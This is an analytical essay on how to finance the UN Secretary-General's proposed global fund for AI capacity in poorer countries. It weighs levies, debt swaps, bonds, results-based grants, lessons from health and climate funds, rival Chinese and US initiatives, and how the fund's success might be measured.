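Most of the shared programmes that supporters of collective provision want do not exist yet, because nobody has paid for them. When UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they asked Secretary-General António Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity in countries that lack it. He responded in July 2025 with a report on voluntary financing (A/79/966). Guterres kept the Advisory Body's aim of giving every country a minimum level of AI capacity, and added a cost figure and a list of ways to raise the money.

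### Five tiers and a minimum

Guterres sorts countries into five tiers, according to their compute, data, skilled workers, national strategy, international ties and digital economy.

| Tier | What a typical country has | Who might finance the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unreliable power and internet, little usable data, usually no strategy | Its own taxpayers, donors and philanthropists |
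| 1: AI experimenters | Basic compute in universities or ministries, and pilot projects in health, education or farming | Mostly the same, because private investors expect low returns |
| 2: AI ready | A national data centre or mid-sized cluster, and some start-ups | Development banks, philanthropists and public-private partnerships |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use of AI, stable power and access to advanced cloud systems | A similar mix, with more private money |
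| 4: AI developers | The ability to train large foundation models | Private investors and lenders |

The tiers have no numerical thresholds, so two officials could place the same country differently.

The fund would mainly help tier 0 countries acquire a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", which consists of some skills, compute, data and reusable models, a national strategy, and international partners. The compute could be a small local facility supplemented by rented cloud services. A country with this minimum could test an AI system in a public service, write better-informed rules and join negotiations over technical standards.

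Guterres expects the minimum to be similar in size in most countries at first. That is reasonable for a team that tests medical chatbots, since Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, needs nearly as many specialists as Ethiopia, with more than 120 million. It is less reasonable for training teachers or serving a finished model, where costs rise with population.

### How far $3 billion would go

Guterres suggests an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, which would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years. In early 2026 he asked for the full $3 billion, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*.

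The Advisory Body had put the annual need at $350 million to $1 billion. The new fund would fall below that range if it spent $1 billion over four years, or $250 million a year, and above it if it spent $3 billion over two years, or $1.5 billion a year.

There were 44 least developed countries when Guterres published the proposal. An equal split would give each $23 million to $68 million in total. Bangladesh, Laos and Nepal were due to leave the category in November 2026, and without them the shares would be $24 million to $73 million. But Guterres also wants to help landlocked developing countries and small island states. Together, the three groups have 92 members, and each country would get $11 million to $33 million.

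A share of $23 million, spent over four years, comes to $5.7 million a year. A government could put $600,000 of that into a small testing team and $500,000 into recordings of a local language. If chip-hours cost $2 each, another $2 million would rent a million of them, enough for three of the 300,000-hour language models in the earlier example. That would leave $2.6 million for teaching, connections and everything else.

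Such a budget is small but could still be useful. Xinhua reports that the UN's scientific panel found developers can adapt language models at modest cost by combining open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The budget would do little about unreliable electricity, however, because a single power plant could cost more than the country's whole share.

### Levies and donations

Guterres expects governments and philanthropists to provide the core of the fund. He also proposes that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. To raise $250 million a year, the platforms would need $500 billion of eligible transactions at the higher rate or $2.5 trillion at the lower rate.

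The model is a charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. According to the United Nations, the charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that rate, a similar levy would take almost eight years to raise $1 billion.

Another advantage of the ticket charge is that governments such as France's impose it by law, so an airline cannot save money by refusing to take part. Guterres describes the technology platforms' payments as donations, so a company could decline and let its rivals pay. The sums might be small enough for companies not to mind, but the fund would have the same free-rider problem among its corporate donors that it is supposed to overcome among governments.

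Gifts in kind would be easier to get than cash. A matching service would let companies offer computing credits or training at cost or below market rates, in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". A cloud provider with idle processors can donate time on them at little cost and may gain customers who later find it hard to switch providers. If credits with a list price of $10 million cost the provider $3 million, the fund should not report them as equivalent to $10 million in cash.

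Guterres also suggests debt swaps, in which a creditor cancels a debt if the borrower spends an equivalent sum on AI capacity. A government that would have repaid the debt in full can spend that money at home instead. But if the government was never going to repay, the swap would require it to spend money on AI that might otherwise have gone to clinics. Guterres acknowledges that swaps would need safeguards.

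### Borrowing against future aid

The most ambitious proposal copies the vaccine bonds that help finance Gavi. Donor governments legally commit to pay a set amount each year for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, as treasury manager, sells bonds backed by these commitments, and Gavi gets the proceeds immediately. The donors' later payments repay the investors. According to the United Nations, the bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years of using them.

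Suppose donors promise an AI fund $50 million a year for 20 years, or $1 billion in total. If investors want a 4 per cent return, the fund could raise about $680 million from them at once. The other $320 million would go to the investors as interest for providing the money early.

That price can be worth paying for vaccines, because a child vaccinated this year may be protected for decades and one who has to wait may die. Guterres considers bonds particularly suitable for data centres because these are expensive to build and bring long-term benefits. But a data centre's processors may be poor value after five years, and in this example the donors would still be paying for them 15 years later. The cost of using AI at a given level of quality has also been falling steeply, so a fund that waited could often buy the same thing for much less.

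Bonds would make more sense for buildings, power lines and some kinds of data. For example, a language whose remaining speakers are old has to be recorded soon, even if recording it would cost less later. Even for these uses, governments that have not yet promised money for one year would have to agree to provide it for 20.

### Paying for results

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is the largest of the health precedents. It has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, or close to $3 billion a year. The most Guterres has requested for AI would therefore cover about one year of the fund's payments.

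The health fund releases money as countries meet agreed targets. National committees design the programmes, independent experts review them, and an inspector general checks how recipients use the money. Guterres thinks an AI fund could work the same way, paying countries when they reach milestones in building capacity.

Health programmes can count things with a known value, such as the number of people taking HIV medicine, because clinical trials have shown what the medicine does. An AI fund has no measure that good. As evidence for training officials, the United Nations reports that over 87 per cent of graduates of a German programme "have implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. But each country has only one national strategy, so several graduates may be credited with the same one, and the country may never pay to carry it out. Rewarding countries for publishing strategies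 would probably produce many strategies, whether or not they were carried out.

Payment by results is also hardest on the countries with the weakest institutions, because they are the most likely to miss a target. Guterres therefore also proposes ordinary grants, because tier 0 countries need to know how much money they will have.

Infectious diseases cross borders in ways doctors can trace, which gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay for treatment elsewhere. There is much less evidence that weak AI regulation in one country harms people in another, so an AI fund would depend more on generosity.

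Even a well-established fund can suffer when a major donor cuts aid to related programmes. In a report to its board, the Global Fund describes "unprecedented disruption" to its grants in 2025. From February of that year, it had to adapt to large cuts in the aid that the United States gives directly to other countries, because some of its programmes worked closely with American ones. An AI fund could face a similar problem if it paid for a testing laboratory and the donor paying the laboratory's staff withdrew.

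### Lessons from nine funds

*Financing the AI Triad*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in February 2026, examines which features of existing funds might suit AI. It first reviews finance for health, climate, infrastructure and technology to identify apparent causes of success and failure, then compares nine large funds. Three work mainly on health (Gavi, the Global Fund and the Global Financing Facility) and four on the environment (the Green Climate Fund, the Global Environment Facility, the Adaptation Fund and the Just Transition Transaction). The other two are the Global Infrastructure Facility and the UN Technology Bank.

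The researchers deliberately chose funds that differ from one another. If a feature recurs in a vaccine fund and an infrastructure fund, it may be useful in an AI fund too. They recommend:

- independent reviewers whom politicians cannot pressure, and a limit of 20 per cent on any contributor's share of the votes;
- fresh contributions every three to five years, and reserves that cover 12 months of planned payments;
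- a few simple measures of performance, which can change as evidence comes in;
- investment plans that recipient countries write themselves;
- up-to-date financial reports, random audits and protection for whistleblowers.

They warn that a fund can fail if narrow interests take control of it, or if it has so few donors that losing one badly damages it.

Under the proposed process, a country would write an investment plan covering compute, data and algorithms. Independent experts would check the plan's technical quality and ethics, and the fund would then pay for about 12 months of work. Further payments would depend on results. As the country progressed, financing would shift from grants and government loans for basic infrastructure to private capital for systems that earn money.

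This method can suggest good rules but cannot prove they work. A fund that failed may also have had independent reviewers and careful audits. The researchers acknowledge this and call the patterns hypotheses. They found no published research on which ways of financing AI succeed in low-income countries, or on whether data, algorithms or compute should come first. Their suggestion that a fund's design may matter more than its size is also a hypothesis.

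Some of the rules would also be expensive for a fund as small as the one Guterres proposes. If it had $1 billion to spend over four years, a 12-month reserve would tie up a quarter of the money. The limit on votes would protect recipients from a dominant donor, but a government willing to give half the money might give less if it got only a fifth of the votes.

A more basic conflict concerns how long the fund should last. Guterres suggests it could be temporary, with goals, benchmarks and an exit strategy, whereas the Oxford researchers want donors to replenish a fund at regular intervals. A temporary fund would be better suited to paying for recordings than for processors, which need repeated replacement.

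The study is also less useful on institutional capacity than on infrastructure. It treats skills and governance as essential but leaves the financing of skills for other work. A first payment that covers 12 months may suit a data project, but few engineers would leave a company for a ministry that could promise them only a year's salary.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 member states, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

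*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for governments to establish the proposed fund in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026).

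The meeting did not produce a binding agreement. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). They observed growing agreement that "sustained investment" is essential, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It is harder to agree on who will make that investment. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a session after the one due in May 2027.

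Ten days after the Geneva meeting, Guterres told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund. Global Issues' *AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'* (2026) also reports that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for the UN's capacity-building network, up from 14 in February. Nominating a centre costs a government little, and the centre may be an institution that already exists.

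At the Barbados summit on 23 November, the fund was still a proposal from Guterres, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The summit called on governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Neither account mentions a pledge to the fund. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the next Secretary-General will have to decide how hard to push for the fund.

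UN agencies already do some of this work on a smaller scale. UNESCO has a training programme for the public sector, and the International Telecommunication Union runs a coalition of 50 partners that teaches AI skills. The UN Development Programme assesses how ready countries are for AI, which can identify what a government lacks but doesn't supply it. Guterres wants these programmes to have more money and better coordination.

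### Chinese and American alternatives

China is building a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. At the same conference, China's planning agency released an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing and security. Tanner and colleagues think China aims to build an alternative structure for governing AI. The signatures show diplomatic support, but recipients will also need to know how much the organisation can spend, who decides where the money goes and whether the help is tied to Chinese suppliers.

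The United States has focused on supply chains. Its Pax Silica initiative had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, and the State Department then invited applications for three grants of $1 million to $50 million each. The grants would pay for a system to speed up and track shipments of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals, starting with a pilot in Panama. The system could make chips easier to deliver, but it would not help countries that cannot afford them.

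Rivalry could benefit poorer countries if each side offered more to outdo the other. It could also leave them with two sets of machines, standards and reporting forms. Guterres proposes an inexpensive platform that could address part of this problem, where funders would meet every quarter to compare plans and find gaps. The platform would have no money of its own, and funders could ignore it. But even a shared list of who is paying for which dataset might stop two donors from recording the same language while a neighbouring one goes unrecorded.

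### Money announced and money spent

Other schemes announced for AI capacity are far larger than the UN fund. In April 2025 a summit in Kigali resolved to set up a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, 20 times the highest figure Guterres has suggested. But the UN warns that several recent announcements had no identified source of money. Even if the Africa AI Fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the schemes announced so far.

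Other promises are smaller but more specific. A coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies launched Current AI in Paris in 2025 with an initial $400 million for open datasets, tools and infrastructure, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Rwanda and the Gates Foundation announced $7.5 million to expand the use of AI in health care, farming and education.

Lists of such promises can contain errors. The Oxford researchers include a Microsoft investment of $14.7 billion in Brazil, but the company announced 14.7 billion reais, worth about $2.7 billion. Investments like this are also commercial, so a data centre in São Paulo may serve paying customers well without giving universities any free computing time.

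India's national programme shows how far spending can lag behind approval. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion, over five years. The government budgeted 5.5 billion rupees for the first financial year and later cut that to 1.7 billion, less than 2 per cent of the five-year total. Large programmes normally start slowly, and careful buying may be better than fast buying, but the approved total is a poor guide to how much help has been delivered.

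| Source of money | Amount | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI | $1 billion to $3 billion | Proposed |
| Africa AI Fund | $60 billion | Announced |
| Current AI | $400 million | Launched with an initial endowment |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion | Approved, with a small first-year budget |
| Centre for the permanent US research resource | $35 million | Awarded |
| Unitaid's ticket charge | Over $2.5 billion | Collected since 2006 |
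| Global Fund (health) | Over $65 billion | Paid out since 2002 |

### The record of shared computing

Governments have more experience of sharing computers within a country or region than across the world. India planned to deploy more than 38,000 chips, and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators. Because chips can sit idle, the Indian figure measures supply rather than use. The American figure counts users but does not show how much computer time each of them got or how many applicants the pilot turned away.

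If 38,000 chips ran all year, they would supply 333 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent use, the country would get only 133 million, at nearly the same cost. An underused programme may therefore benefit more from engineers who help its users than from extra chips. The case for buying more chips is stronger when a programme is always full and turns away good projects.

How chips are allocated matters as much as how many there are. India gave the start-up Sarvam 4,096 chips for six months to train a large model for Indian languages. Running constantly, they would supply about 18 million chip-hours, enough to train 60 of the smaller models in the earlier example. Concentrating the chips on one project might produce a model good enough for wide use, whereas dividing them among many would support more languages and train more engineers. The better choice depends on whether others can use the large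 model, so it would be reasonable to require recipients of such grants to publish their models.

EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing programme, sorts its AI users by the size of their request. Companies can get small amounts of time quickly, but experts review requests for more than 50,000 chip-hours. This keeps small teams from waiting behind large ones. However, applicants generally have to be based in the EU or an associated country, which excludes researchers in countries such as Malawi and makes the programme a club good rather than a global public good.

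In 2024 Switzerland launched the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) with universities and research groups, including Data Science Africa. The network aims to give researchers in poorer regions expert help and time on existing European supercomputers. This costs much less than building a new centre and avoids dependence on unreliable local electricity. But users get only the time that the supercomputers' owners can spare, and may lose it when demand in Europe rises.

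### What safety research gets

Some international funds for safety research have raised money, but the sums have been small. In October 2023 four AI companies and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund with just over $10 million for independent researchers. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute and partners from several countries announced the Alignment Project, with £15 million (about $20 million) for alignment research. Together, the two funds started with about 3 per cent of the smallest sum that Guterres has suggested for capacity.

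This comparison leaves out the much larger sums that AI companies and national institutes spend on their own safety work. It also compares money that donors have provided or promised with money that the UN has only requested. Still, both funds are tiny compared with what the Venice scientists demanded, which was up to a third of global spending on AI research and development.

Safety research is easier to start because a few willing donors can pay for it and publish the results without 92 investment plans or a presence in every recipient country. Safety research and capacity building could also share a budget. If a $1 billion capacity fund set aside 5 per cent for tests and safety findings that anyone could use, that $50 million would be more than the two safety funds had at their launch.

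### Signs of success

Guterres wants the fund to publish a yearly report on how recipients' abilities and use of AI have changed, and what that has done for development. The UN's scientific panel warns that compute, models and the number of people trained are an incomplete guide. A useful report would therefore track things that could turn out badly:

- how often a health chatbot gives dangerous answers in a local language, before and after the fund pays to improve it;
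- how many systems a regulator tests, and how many it rejects or sends back for repair;
- what share of a centre's chip-hours people use, and how many sound applications it refuses;
- whether trained officials are still in public service after three years;
- whether the centre is still running two years after the grant ends.

A fund would also need to know what would have happened without it. Chatbots may improve in Wolof because a company releases a better model, regardless of what a ministry in Dakar does. Because a small fund could not start in all 92 vulnerable states at once, it could compare the first countries to receive money with similar ones still waiting. If both groups improved equally, the money probably made little difference. The fund should also check whether recipients cut their own AI spending when the grants arrived.

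Those results would show whether the fund works as aid. To show that it supplies a global public good, the fund would have to count benefits outside the countries it pays. It could record how many other governments use a test it financed, and how many faults developers fix for everyone after its testing teams find them. If a team in Dakar found only faults in software that Senegal had bought for itself, the grant could still be good aid, but Senegal should take over the cost once it was able to.
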